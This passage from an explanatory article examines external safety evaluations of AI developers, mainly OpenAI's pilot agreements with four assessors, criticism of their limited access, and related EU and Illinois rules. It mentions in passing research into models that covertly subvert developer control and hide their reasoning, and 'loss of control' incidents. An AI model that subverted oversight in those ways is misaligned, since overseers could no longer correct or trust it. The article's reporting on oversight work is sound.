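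METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently. METR's arrangement is still far more open than a red-teaming network, where a member's doubts might never be shared outside the company.

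### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal, and some assessments include access to OpenAI's monitoring systems.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' intentions | Four months, with six staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
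| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | – | Will publish some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

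*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out the terms of Apollo's work with OpenAI. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

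Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep important findings out of Apollo's reports, since an employee may be the only person able to reveal that nobody follows a written safety rule.

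Transluce gave the fullest account of its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will also give the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so that people other than OpenAI's management will see them.

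Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Its staff will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is not well placed to judge whether the run was safe. Mowshowitz also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

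### The dispute over employee-level access

Many AI safety researchers objected that these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, gave specific reasons in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI had not approved in advance contacted Apollo, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

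OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run. The two have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Mowshowitz also criticised the scope of the four projects, pointing out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That seems the most important omission, because a company's own account is least useful on that question.

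Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but they saw the arrangements from the inside.

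Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The article disclosed that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. But the argument doesn't depend on the magazine's reporting, because Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who had not been approved in advance, and that there was a process for getting statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI and was lead author of its paper on external red teaming, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

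OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can offer more. But the assessors will still see models and training records that outsiders have rarely been able to examine. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. By then it should be clearer whether access is growing, and OpenAI's decisions on Transluce's requests for more access will give an earlier indication.

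### What the rules ask for

Developers agreed to these assessments voluntarily. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other companies signed in September 2026, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work, according to RBC-Ukraine. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

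The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary guide that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its second draft included external evaluation as Measure 16, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* counts both independent audits and red teaming as external evaluations. The final version, from July 2025, asks signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip this step if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

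Having its own network probably would not be enough for a developer to meet this provision. The members are outsiders, and many would be qualified. But in an ordinary campaign they supply examples of failures while the developer sets the scope and reaches the conclusion, so it would be hard to call their work an independent evaluation. A developer might come closer if it used the network as a list of possible third-party evaluators, commissioning a few members to design and run their own evaluation and letting them report the result.

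An Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. A red-teaming network almost certainly could not meet this requirement. An auditor normally checks an organisation's conduct against a standard and takes responsibility for the conclusion, whereas red teamers attack a model or product and report what happened. An auditor could use the red teamers' records as evidence, for example to check whether a developer fixed the faults they found.

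Audits would not completely solve the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which sometimes leads to lenient audits. But financial auditors work to published standards and can be punished for serious failures. AI evaluators have few such standards or penalties so far, so more depends on how each agreement is written. In a court case, the developer does not choose who examines it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro).

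### Why a network can earn a score of 10%

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 10% for open-ended red teaming, although its safety framework mentions a "red teaming network". Open-ended red teaming means searching for dangers that the company has not already listed, but Amazon's passage describes experts in risks that its framework already covers.

The researchers also scored what companies commit to in their frameworks. Amazon does not promise to run an open-ended search before each release, say what expertise and resources the testers would have, or explain what it would do if they found a new kind of risk. Amazon may test its models more thoroughly than this suggests, and the 10% score does not measure its testers' skill. A developer could improve its score considerably by making those commitments, without adding anyone to its network.
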